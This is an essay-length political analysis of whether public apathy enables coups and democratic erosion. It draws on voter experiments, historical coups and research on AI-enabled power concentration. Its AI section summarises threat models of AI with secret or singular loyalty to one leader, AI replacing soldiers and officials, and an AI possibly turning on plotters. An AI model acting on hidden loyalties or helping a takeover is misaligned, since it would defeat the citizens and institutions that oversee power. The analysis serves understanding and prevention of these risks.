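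The study is strong evidence against Tocqueville's account of the isolated citizen, but weak evidence that political interest is dangerous, because most of these clubs considered themselves apolitical. A member of a pigeon club may have been as indifferent to politics as anyone in Germany. Dense networks spread whatever message people bring to them. Members of the gymnastics club who met Emil Wissner there could equally have learned there that their neighbours were ready to resist.

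### Voters who forgive their own side

A more direct test would take people who know that a politician is breaking the rules and see whether they mind enough to do something about it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, ran such a test on American voters. They began with a model of the choice a voter faces. On a single issue, her payoff from a candidate is

*u* = −*a*(*x* − *y*)² − *dM*,

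where *x* is the policy she wants and *y* is the candidate's policy. *M* is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. The weight *a* measures how much she cares about the issue, and *d* how much she cares about democracy.

Imagine voters spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with *a* at 1 and *d* at 4. The candidates stand at 4 and 6, so everyone above 5 votes for the one at 6. If that candidate then proposes to ignore the courts, the dividing line moves from 5 to 6, and he loses a tenth of the electorate. Now put the candidates at 2 and 8. The same proposal moves the line only from 5 to 5⅓, and he loses about 3%. Voters value democracy exactly as much as before, but defending it now means electing someone whose policies they find much worse. In general the line moves by

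*d* / (2*a* × the distance between the candidates).

The formula also helps clarify what defenders of apathy have in mind. Morris-Jones's tolerant citizen has a low *a*, because he does not mind much who wins, and a fairly high *d*, which makes him an excellent guardian of democracy. A fanatic has a very high *a*. But someone who is apathetic in the strict sense cares little about policy or democracy, so both *a* and *d* are low. If apathy halves both, their ratio stays the same, so she is no more willing to punish an abuse than a keen voter with the same opinions, and she is less likely to vote.

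In 2018, Graham and Svolik asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices, each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' ages, parties, policies and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, for example that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or that the state should close polling stations in areas that supported the other party. The wording was neutral, but in an earlier survey the vast majority of the same respondents had recognised such practices as undemocratic.

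An undemocratic position cut a candidate's support from 50% to 38.3%. In pairs of candidates that resembled real elections, where each candidate's policies matched their party's, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. About 13% of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate if their own party's candidate took such a position. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. Voters who saw little difference in policy between the candidates punished undemocratic behaviour at four times the rate of those who strongly favoured one of them.

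A 2017 special election in Montana for the US House of Representatives produced a similar result. On the eve of the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters were absentee voters, who had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare those votes with the ones that people cast after the news broke. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won. An assault on one reporter is far less serious than a seizure of power, but the election shows that the pattern isn't confined to surveys.

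These voters were not apathetic. They had to read about each candidate before choosing, they mostly knew which positions were undemocratic, and the strongest partisans were the most forgiving of those positions. They would notice a takeover but fail to act against it because they wanted their side to win. Graham and Svolik also found that the more strongly respondents preferred a candidate with an undemocratic position, the more likely they were to abstain. An observer who saw only the fall in turnout might attribute it to lack of interest.

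The experiment does not support a general defence of apathy, because much depends on who is apathetic. In a hypothetical electorate of 100, 43 voters are loyal to the party on the right, 37 are loyal to the party on the left, and 20 are moderates who usually split evenly, so the right normally wins by 53 to 47. If its candidate promises to defy the courts, and two of his loyalists and five of his ten moderates switch to the left, he loses by 54 to 46. If the two loyalists still switch but all the moderates have lost interest and stay at home, he wins by 41 to 39. Morris-Jones counted on people without strong convictions to keep fanatics in check, but at an election they can do so only by voting.

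### When elites move first

On 20 July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Prussia's elected government by emergency decree. He had very little support in parliament and no mass movement of his own. Six months later he helped to persuade President Paul von Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. By then the Nazis had some 850,000 members and a private army that alarmed the regular army, and Satyanath and colleagues note that the party's size was essential to its bargaining power. Hitler therefore owed his appointment both to the millions of Germans who had mobilised behind him and to the few conservatives who chose to let him into government.

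Nancy Bermeo's *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003) tests the belief that people abandon democracy for extremists when times get hard. It covers twenty cases. Seventeen are breakdowns of democracy: all those in Europe between the Russian Revolution and the Second World War, and all those in South America in which the right took power after Fidel Castro's victory in Cuba. The other three are democracies that came through serious crises intact. Germany fitted the pattern but was exceptional. Elsewhere, people's political loyalties were surprisingly stable, and what looked like polarisation among voters came largely from other sources, such as the extension of the vote to new groups, the mobilisation of previous non-voters, and defections by politicians.

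In Bermeo's account, political elites polarised themselves and then mistook the actions of a few for the preferences of the many. A crowd of 100,000 in the capital can easily seem to represent a country of ten million, though 99% of the population is somewhere else. Politicians and generals who see such crowds may conclude that the country is on the edge of revolution and that only a dictatorship can save it. A small crowd could have this effect even if it represented only its own members, though whether protests tend to come before coups is a separate question.

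This is a problem for the first objection, because the best evidence that civic engagement can feed a dictatorship comes from Germany, which Bermeo considers the exception. Her evidence is also limited. Opinion polls barely existed in interwar Europe, so historians have to infer what people wanted largely from election returns, which don't show how calmly a voter would have accepted a coup.

The data are better for contemporary Europe. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, Bartels (2023) disputed the belief that a populist wave in public opinion has endangered European democracy. As Beyond the Horizon's *Book Review* describes, he used nearly two decades of data from the European Social Survey, which repeats many of its questions across the continent every two years. Bartels found that Europe has always had substantial populist sentiment, but he saw no wave. According to an IIEA summary, he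 also argued that support for right-wing populist parties had grown only modestly, and that the ambitions of populist politicians, the failures of mainstream parties and excited media coverage explained much of the growth. Where democracy did erode, leaders were exploiting long-standing weaknesses.

If Bartels is right, a government trying to prevent democratic erosion would learn little from shifts in public mood and much more from what ambitious leaders do in office. But voters can sometimes still remove such leaders, as Hungary's did in 2026 after Orbán had spent four terms rewriting the country's rules.

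### Leaders who expect no resistance

Bartels's finding concerns change, but the argument about apathy can also concern a constant condition. Suppose ten countries have equally passive publics, and in three of them a leader sets out to weaken the courts and the press and succeeds. In a comparison of the ten, leaders would account for the whole difference, because public opinion was the same everywhere. A more active public might still have stopped all three, but the comparison can't test this because none of the countries had one. The "chronic vulnerabilities" that Bartels says leaders exploit could well include inattentive citizens.

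A prime minister who believes that closing a newspaper will lose her the next election may leave it alone, and then the public has nothing to resist. Graham and Svolik use this logic to explain when democracy enforces itself. Politicians obey the rules if they expect that breaking them would drive away enough of their own supporters. When politicians do break the rules, a historian will correctly record that elites made the decision, but they may have made it partly because they expected the public to put up with it.

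This defence makes the apathy view impossible to disprove if every elite decision counts as evidence of public passivity. To be useful, the view has to predict that equally ambitious leaders will get further in seizing power where citizens are less interested in politics, after allowing for polarisation and the strength of parties and courts. Bermeo's cases and Bartels's surveys don't settle whether that is true, since the two scholars were mainly asking whether ordinary people had turned against democracy.

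Bermeo's account even leaves some room for the view that public silence can do harm. Elites could mistake a few noisy extremists for the nation partly because they heard from nobody else. If more of the people who wanted neither revolution nor dictatorship had spoken up, elites would have found it harder to make that mistake, or at least to use it as an excuse. Those who stayed silent were not necessarily apathetic, since some were surely frightened and others had no party that spoke for them. But the case for apathy as a calming influence looks weak if leaders cannot tell whether a quiet public is calm or has withdrawn from politics.

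The claim that apathy is a precondition is much weaker. More than four in five German voters took part in every national parliamentary election from 1930 to 1933, and the republic still fell. Graham and Svolik's respondents show how a democracy can also fall without stormtroopers, when a leader's supporters follow events closely but excuse what the leader does. Even a large, organised public that opposes a takeover can lose. The Social Democrats who led Prussia in July 1932 had hundreds of thousands of members and close ties to the trade unions. Many of their followers were waiting for a call to act, but with millions out of work and the army on Papen's side, their leaders decided against a general strike and challenged the takeover in court.

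## The case that AI lets rulers do without the public

A strike works badly when many others would take the strikers' jobs, which is one reason the Prussian Social Democrats did not call one in 1932. Even so, Papen needed police officers to obey his orders and clerks to keep the ministries running. Some researchers think advanced AI could replace all these people with a workforce that would never run out or change sides. A ruler might then not need the public's cooperation, even if the public were alert and determined to resist.

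### Replacements for soldiers and officials

Davidson and colleagues start from the many people who can stop a takeover by refusing to help. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because they are loyal to elected government and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Officials can also refuse, as in October 1973, when the two most senior people at the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon over Watergate. The third most senior dismissed him that evening, but the departures helped set off a public uproar. If an AI system that obeyed the president had been able to do the job, Nixon would not have needed to find a willing official.

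The AI they have in mind would outperform leading human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and could also control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond the systems of the time. But there could eventually be a great deal of it. They expected the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI got as much out of each calculation as a brain does, the company could run somewhere between

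10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

digital workers, day and night. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, so it is hardly a forecast, but even a million experts who never slept would be a great help to someone planning a coup.

A small group might come to control such a workforce in several ways. Under what Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, the AI openly puts one leader's orders above everything else, including the law. A president could argue that military robots owe obedience to the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis perhaps nobody would insist on settling what the robots should do if he gave an illegal order. Secret loyalty means that the AI appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. The head of an AI company could in principle have more control over an army's machines than its generals do, without the generals knowing.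 Exclusive access means that a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else and use it to plan, persuade or hack their way to power, perhaps while the army is still entirely human.

On this account, a company's chief executive could stage a coup, although Powell and Thyne's definition rules this out because he is not part of the state. Each of the three dangers affects a different step of public resistance. Secret loyalty would keep people from noticing a takeover in time, and exclusive access could help plotters convince everyone that resistance was hopeless. Under singular loyalty, people could notice the takeover in time and resist it, and still not hurt the ruler.

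A coup would not require automating a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten were enough in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces win because the rest of the army stays out, sometimes believing the outcome is already decided. But those soldiers are still choosing to stay out, and a coup by a few hundred robots would also depend on that choice.

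After a takeover, the new ruler could use AI to replace his own allies as well as strikers. Generals and ministers who back a coup normally expect a share of the spoils because the new ruler will still need them. Without that assurance, they would have good reason to refuse their support at the start, while it was still needed. The elites whose choices matter so much in Bermeo's account would therefore have nearly as much to fear as the public.

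### Where the money comes from

Rulers also need people's taxes to fund the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by workers' taxes gets a return on schools, roads and fair courts. If AI did most of the work, the taxes would come from AI companies instead, and spending on people would no longer bring that return.

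The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil and Norway about 30%. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine would see a rise towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

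If AI replaced human work as a government's main source of revenue, a strike would cost the government less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from human work and half of all workers stop. It loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If human work supplies only 10% of its revenue, the same strike costs it 5%.

But oil states do not all treat their people alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, concluded that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So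 a ruler who does not need his people for revenue may still provide for them if he fears them.

Fear of revolt might not push a ruler with advanced AI to share wealth. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that such a ruler could spot nearly every serious threat early and might defeat an armed uprising with drones. A ruler who shares wealth only out of fear can also stop sharing it once the danger has passed.

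Norway escaped the resource curse. One possible explanation is that it had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that countries with fairly high levels of democracy generally did not become less democratic after discovering oil, whereas most others did. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Davidson and Finnveden, suggested another in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: Norway may depend less on oil than other producers do. By her rough figures, the Gulf states get about 70% of their revenue from oil and Equatorial Guinea about 90%. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, and no established democracy has depended that heavily on one source.

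The Democratic Republic of Congo is a problem for her explanation. It gets about a third of its revenue from mining, about the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live in extreme poverty. Good institutions seem to matter even when countries rely on resource revenue to a similar degree, so much could depend on how healthy a democracy is when automation begins.

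AI could make rulers even less dependent on the public than oil does, because oil production still needs workers. In 1978, striking oil workers in Iran helped bring down the Shah. If a government lived on taxes from fully automated companies, those companies would have no workers who could strike.

A more basic objection is that political rights may not depend on economic usefulness. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pointed out that retired and unemployed people can vote and that democracies broadly represent their interests. Hadshar agreed that values matter but did not want to rely on them alone. Pensioners are also a poor test of whether rights depend on usefulness, since they live among people who work, and their votes count because officials tally them honestly and soldiers accept the result.

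### Influence lost without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the state with no conspiracy and no sudden leap in AI. Citizens influence governments deliberately, by voting and campaigning, but also without trying, because a government cannot function unless people work, pay taxes, enforce the law and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may be even more important than voting. States invested in mass schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

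Competition would gradually remove rulers' need for the public. A ministry that uses AI may cost less to run than one full of clerks, and an army that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that does not. Each change could look like progress, since crime might fall, public services might improve, and petty corruption might become rarer. Politicians would still pass the laws, but AI systems would advise them on which to pass, draft them and help to interpret them, until most citizens could no longer follow the law well enough to challenge it.

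This could make a later seizure of power much easier by removing the people who might have refused to help, but it would not itself be one, because no small group would have taken anything. The process would also be very hard to notice, since even someone who read the news every day would see only a series of sensible-looking reforms. A government that did notice might try to protect human jobs, but the companies that profited from automation could spend some of their profits on changing its policy. Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe incentives, so they give little idea of how long all this would take. They also assume that AI can outcompete people in almost every role.

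### Elections that decide little

In her interview, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from AI systems that favour the companies operating those systems. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape much of what people believe. The citizens Tocqueville described also wanted comfort from the state and regularly elected their master, but their state still needed their work and taxes.

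Almost nobody wants such a future, but people might still fail to prevent it. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar attributes this partly to what she calls epistemic interference, the loss of people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. Powerful people might cause this deliberately, by hiding what their AI can do or by running persuasion campaigns that target individual politicians. It could also happen by accident, if events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, or if people come to depend on AI advisers that are slightly biased towards the companies that built them. Hadshar calls this the least studied part of her argument and says that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

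Qureshi doubted that the public would be so easy to mislead, because most people would not expect a chatbot to be impartial about the company that made it. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust a good deal of what they read on the internet. She also worried less about the general public than about groups such as journalists and judges, who may have to use AI to keep up with the volume of information. Her reply is plausible, but the argument then requires a bias strong enough to matter and too subtle for professional sceptics to detect.

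Few of the voters she imagines are apathetic in the strict sense, and most would show up in a survey as interested in politics. Some campaign for better handouts and others for the rights of the AI systems they are dating, but hardly anyone campaigns for limits on the government's power. If they stayed home during a takeover, it would mostly be because they did not know about it or were pleased with how things were going.

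### When engagement stops helping

The formula for the five steps shows how much could change. If each step has an 80% chance of going right, the public stops about 33% of takeovers. Now suppose AI cuts the last step, the chance that public action costs the ruler enough to matter, to 10%, and leaves the other four alone:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Even a perfect public, certain to notice the takeover, condemn it, coordinate and act, would succeed only 10% of the time.

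An apathetic public might have a 50% chance at each of the first four steps. Its chances of stopping a takeover compare with those of the engaged public as follows:

| | Last step at 80% | Last step at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Engaged public (80% at each earlier step)** | 33% | 4% |
| **Apathetic public (50% at each earlier step)** | 5% | 0.6% |

In both columns, an engaged public is about six and a half times as likely to succeed as an apathetic one. While rulers still need people, an engaged public stops 28 more takeovers in every 100, but once they do not, it stops only three or four more. The numbers are invented, and AI would probably affect the earlier steps too, but they illustrate how apathy could matter a great deal before an AI-enabled takeover and hardly at all afterwards.

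The public would have to act before it had much to react to. Its future leverage may depend on whom military robots obey, how many companies supply the army's AI, and whether AI systems refuse to help with a takeover. Many people who follow elections closely have never thought about these subjects. A country could therefore have high turnout and lively debate while its public still let this leverage go. Once the economy and army were fully automated, a government could cancel an election without losing much. Citizens might be furious, but Hadshar could not see why their anger would matter.

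### Why rulers might go on needing people

Rulers could not replace everyone with machines at once, and until they did, the people who build, install and guard those machines could refuse to cooperate. Qureshi pointed out that armies buy equipment slowly and that their existing suppliers have strong reasons to resist newcomers. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because the United States believed it was racing Nazi Germany to an atomic bomb. She worries more about armies that adopt AI slowly than about those that adopt it steadily, because the slow ones may have had little practice at vetting AI when a crisis forces them to hurry.

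Automation could also stay partial for a long time. If AI takes over office work well before it can do manual work such as plumbing, manual workers may have more bargaining power than they do now, and Hadshar hopes that people would use such a period to strengthen their institutions. If machines did 99% of a country's work but human technicians still had to maintain its power stations, those technicians could bring everything to a halt. But they would be few enough for a ruler to pay lavishly or watch closely. They would then be much like group B in Weingast's game, whom the ruler bribes to stand aside while he plunders group A.

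A would-be ruler would find it harder to seize power if many other people had equally good AI. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the cost of developing the most advanced systems was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold. Two years after a breakthrough, a rival could match it with a ninth of the computing power, but would still be behind the leader, whose newest systems would by then cost about six times as much to develop.

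How much this lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress in the first four months as the field has recently made in three years. A four-month lead would then be enormous. If progress stayed steady, the same lead would be modest, and legislatures, courts and competing companies might keep one another in check much as they do now.

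Plotters might also hesitate to trust AI. 80,000 Hours notes that if AI does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, anyone who used it to seize power would have to worry that it might turn on them. Human accomplices can also betray a plot, but plotters have more experience judging people than judging AI.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is evidence from China that AI already helps rulers control the public. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and whether it helped suppress further unrest. They used almost three million government contracts and news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

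When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the following quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, including thunder, rain and visibility, on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

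It is harder to tell whether the technology prevents protest, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by comparing places during weather that usually brings unrest. There was less unrest in prefectures where the police had already built up more facial recognition. Purchases by other branches of government made no such difference, which suggests that the police technology was responsible rather than local wealth or a general taste for new technology. The test is indirect, and the researchers did not think AI was the main reason for China's political stability.

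Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so AI was already replacing some of the people the state relied on. Protest even helped to improve the technology, as companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest.

Facial recognition cameras probably discourage people from joining a strike or a march, because the police can identify them afterwards. But officers still have to make the arrests, and the cameras do not make a protest harmless to the government once it has begun. They therefore mainly affect whether people act, whereas Davidson and colleagues are concerned with whether acting would achieve anything. The data also cover only one technology and stop in 2020.

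### How far replacement has gone

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six more recent systems from six countries:

- the United States: Flock Safety's number-plate readers
- Britain: police vans with live facial recognition
- the Netherlands: SlimmeCheck, a tool for screening welfare applications
- Israel: Lavender, which the army has used to mark suspected militants as targets
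- China: the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people in Xinjiang for the police
- Russia: Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro

All six pick out people or vehicles, but an officer or soldier still has to investigate, stop, arrest or attack them.

Sania and colleagues had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies but found many of the same weaknesses in both, including gaps in regulation and users who ignored safeguards. Systems controlled by security services and armies often had no formal oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

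When people ignore the safeguards, a ruler can get some of the benefit of replacing them while they are still in their jobs. An officer who has to approve each of a machine's recommendations can refuse, as Sharp thought a ruler's helpers always could. But if he approves them all without looking, he cooperates as routinely as the clerk who processes the payroll on the Monday after a coup.

Sania and colleagues could study only systems with enough public documentation in English, and armies may secretly have more advanced ones. Judging by these six, governments use AI mostly to watch people and choose targets, and they still depend on people to act on the results. An officer planning a coup with such tools would still have to get soldiers to leave their barracks, and those soldiers could change their minds when they met a crowd.

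## Does public resistance change how coups end?

The competing views of apathy depend on three disputed factual questions: whether public action changes how a takeover ends, whether citizens lose interest in politics before a takeover or only after it, and whether AI makes people less engaged or makes their engagement useless. Coups provide the best evidence on the first question because there have been hundreds and most end within days.

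### Joining the winning side

When a coup attempt begins, military officers have to choose a side within hours, knowing very little. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) tried to explain how they choose. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, spent 300 hours interviewing participants, and studied seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union in detail.

Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to a review by the historian Danny Orbach, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They joined the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. On this account, plotters who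 seize the main radio station do better to announce that they have already won than to justify the coup, because officers who believe the announcement will join them and make it true. Generals are better placed than captains to create that belief, and their coups succeed more often.

Singh concluded that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers, and that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. The reviewer for Good Authority once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed an overwhelming majority against military rule, but later conceded to Singh that such surveys are a poor guide to how people will respond when a coup happens.

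A crowd could still affect what officers expect. If a colonel thinks the plotters have a 70% chance of succeeding, he has good reason to join them. If 50,000 people then surround parliament, he has to ask whether other units will fire on the crowd. Once he puts the plotters' chances below half, he has reason to wait or change sides, and so do the officers watching him.

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building, with tens of thousands of people outside. The plotters had far more force. But in Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that portrayed them as decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, and they called off the attack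 on the building. The crowd probably made Yeltsin's story more believable, since soldiers would have had to kill many civilians to get inside.

Most Soviet citizens did nothing during those three days, and few workers answered Yeltsin's call for a general strike. This is weak evidence of apathy, because some people sympathised with the plotters, others were afraid, and many were presumably waiting to see who would win, as Singh's officers did.

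Orbach objects that Singh's evidence is lopsided because his data begin in 1950 and seven of his eight detailed cases come from one African country. Later datasets are similarly lopsided. Africa and the Americas account for 69% of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data, and Europe for less than 3%.

He also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers in seizing much of central Tokyo and assassinating political and military leaders. For several hours, undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way. Then the emperor ordered his generals to crush the revolt, and after that nobody important could support it. Officers may still have been backing the likely winner, but their shared reverence for the emperor determined who that would be. The attachment to civilian government that Finer described could work the same way,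 because a general who knows that his colleagues consider a coup unthinkable will expect it to fail.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is harder to fit into Singh's account. The plotters captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as he would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach concluded that Singh should reconsider his view of street demonstrations. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said it was not yet clear whether social media could change the course of a coup. He thought Twitter informed people privately, whereas a broadcast also lets them know that everyone else has heard the same thing.

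### Berlin without power or typists

A public can also defeat a coup without changing any officer's mind. In March 1920, soldiers and right-wing veterans led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes 2017), a study for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, reports that almost all of the German army either supported them or stayed neutral. By Singh's logic, the coup should have succeeded, but public resistance defeated it.

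The elected government fled, eventually to Stuttgart, and called a general strike. Up to 12 million workers took part, in a country of about 60 million. Gas, water and electricity failed in Berlin, and the banks refused to give the plotters money. The plotters could not even find secretaries to type their memos. Kapp gave up on the fifth day.

Zunes distinguishes between controlling government buildings and controlling the state. Finer had similarly observed that soldiers cannot run a complicated society by themselves. The Kapp Putsch is therefore strong evidence for Sharp's theory of noncooperation, though it also shows how much that theory depends on work that only people can do.

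Apathy explains little about those who stayed out of the struggle. Neutral officers often sympathized with Kapp or were unwilling to fire on other soldiers. Apathy also does not explain why the Social Democrats called a general strike in 1920 but not in 1932, when unemployment was high and the army backed Papen.

### Six hours in Seoul

The South Korean parliament had less time to act than the German strikers. President Yoon announced martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Thousands of people hurried to the National Assembly, where some blocked military vehicles and others helped lawmakers over the fence. Staff inside barricaded the doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

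When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said that parliament had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Some soldiers had not known where they were going and might have hesitated even if no citizens had been there. But the longer they hesitated, the more likely a vote became, and after the vote a commander had much less reason to think that Yoon would win.

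Protesters had a clearer influence on what happened next. On 7 December most of Yoon's party boycotted an impeachment vote, which failed. A week later, with a huge crowd outside, enough of its members defected for the motion to pass with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The crowd could make Yoon's allies worry about their own futures, even though it had no power to remove him. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, reports that mass protests often change regimes by altering the incentives of elites instead of overthrowing them.

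Most South Koreans stayed at home on the night of 3 December. Few can have approved of martial law, since about three-quarters wanted Yoon impeached in a Gallup Korea poll the following week. Some were asleep, many lived hours from Seoul, and others must have been frightened. A few thousand people in the right place were enough that night. Apathy in the rest of the country might therefore have made little immediate difference, but it could have mattered much more over the following ten days.

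### How rarely civilians resist

Berlin, Moscow and Seoul are famous partly because such resistance is unusual. Aslan and Özkan (2023), in *When do civilians resist military coup attempts?*, searched existing datasets for every case of ordinary civilians mobilising against a military coup and found only 19. By comparison, *Coups and regimes*, an online analysis that uses Powell and Thyne's definition, lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded.

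The two counts may not cover exactly the same events, so this calculation is rough. Civilians resisted in about 4% of attempts. Even if they had defeated all 19 of those coups, the other 227 failures, or 92% of the total, would have had other causes. Most failed coups fail because other soldiers oppose them or refuse to join, as we would expect on the elite view.

To find out why civilians resist, Aslan and Özkan compared eight of these cases with six coups that met no civilian resistance. A widespread desire for change and a leader who embodied it could make resistance more likely. But it mattered more whether supporters had the organisation to mobilise people in the capital and the largest cities, and whether the threatened leaders themselves resisted. Erdoğan speaking on his aide's phone, Yeltsin in the parliament building and the German government that called the strike all fit this pattern.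 Fourteen cases are too few to show how much each condition adds, especially since the researchers chose them by whether resistance occurred. Still, the comparison suggests that people often stay home after a coup because they lack organisation or their leader is silent, and that they may care a good deal but not know where to go.

Civilians can also resist and lose. Zunes describes how new rulers crushed impressive campaigns against coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. Both coups succeeded although many citizens cared enough to fight them, which refutes the claim that apathy is a precondition.

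### Protesters who open the door

Protests can also make coup attempts more likely. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (Johnson and Thyne, 2018) examines 403 coup attempts between 1951 and 2005. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, protests near the capital raised the likelihood of an attempt by nearly 250%, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75% and violent ones by 13%.

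These are relative increases in a small risk. *Coups and regimes* puts the average at about 4 coup attempts per 100 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). From that baseline, nonviolent protest would raise the annual risk to about 7%, violent protest to 4.5%, and protest near the capital to 14%.

Johnson and Thyne argue that protests mark a government as illegitimate, help plotters coordinate, and make foreign governments less likely to punish whoever removes it. Peace Science Digest inferred that nonviolence is nearly six times as effective as violence at bringing about change. But that change may be a coup the protesters never wanted. Hard times could also cause both the protests and the coups.

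The link between mass mobilisation and coup attempts may also have mostly disappeared. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, found that for several decades after 1945, coup attempts were more common following mass mobilisation, but that this relationship weakened steadily from the 1960s and was no longer statistically significant by the mid-1990s. They suggest that armies may have become less willing to seize power after the Cold War and that foreign sanctions against coups grew stronger. Huntington's warning about participation growing faster than institutions therefore seems to fit his own time better than the present.

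Other civilians openly support coups. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature*, by the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou, covers all 242 successful military coups since 1950. In 189 of them (78%), some civilians helped instigate the coup or consolidate it afterwards. In Sudan in 2021, for example, disgruntled members of the transitional government organised protests calling on the army to intervene, and it did so within days. In most of the coups without civilian support, one member of a junta ousted another.

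The data leave out failed attempts, so the 78% figure does not show that support makes a coup more likely to succeed. The figure also counts any support at all, which might come from one party or a few hundred marchers while most of the population objects. Still, a study that counted only resistance would miss these supporters, some of whom are among the most politically active people in the country.

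### Niamey, 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani's presidential guard detained Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Some of Bazoum's supporters marched towards the palace until guards fired shots to disperse them. The next day the army command endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between different forces. Ghanaian officers had given Singh a similar reason.

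The crowds that followed mostly favoured the new rulers. M62, a coalition of civil society organisations, drew more people than the earlier protests for Bazoum, and when neighbouring states threatened to intervene, thousands enlisted in a militia to defend the junta, as the Baker Institute describes. Because the largest demonstrations came after the army had chosen its side, they probably did more to keep the junta in power than to put it there.

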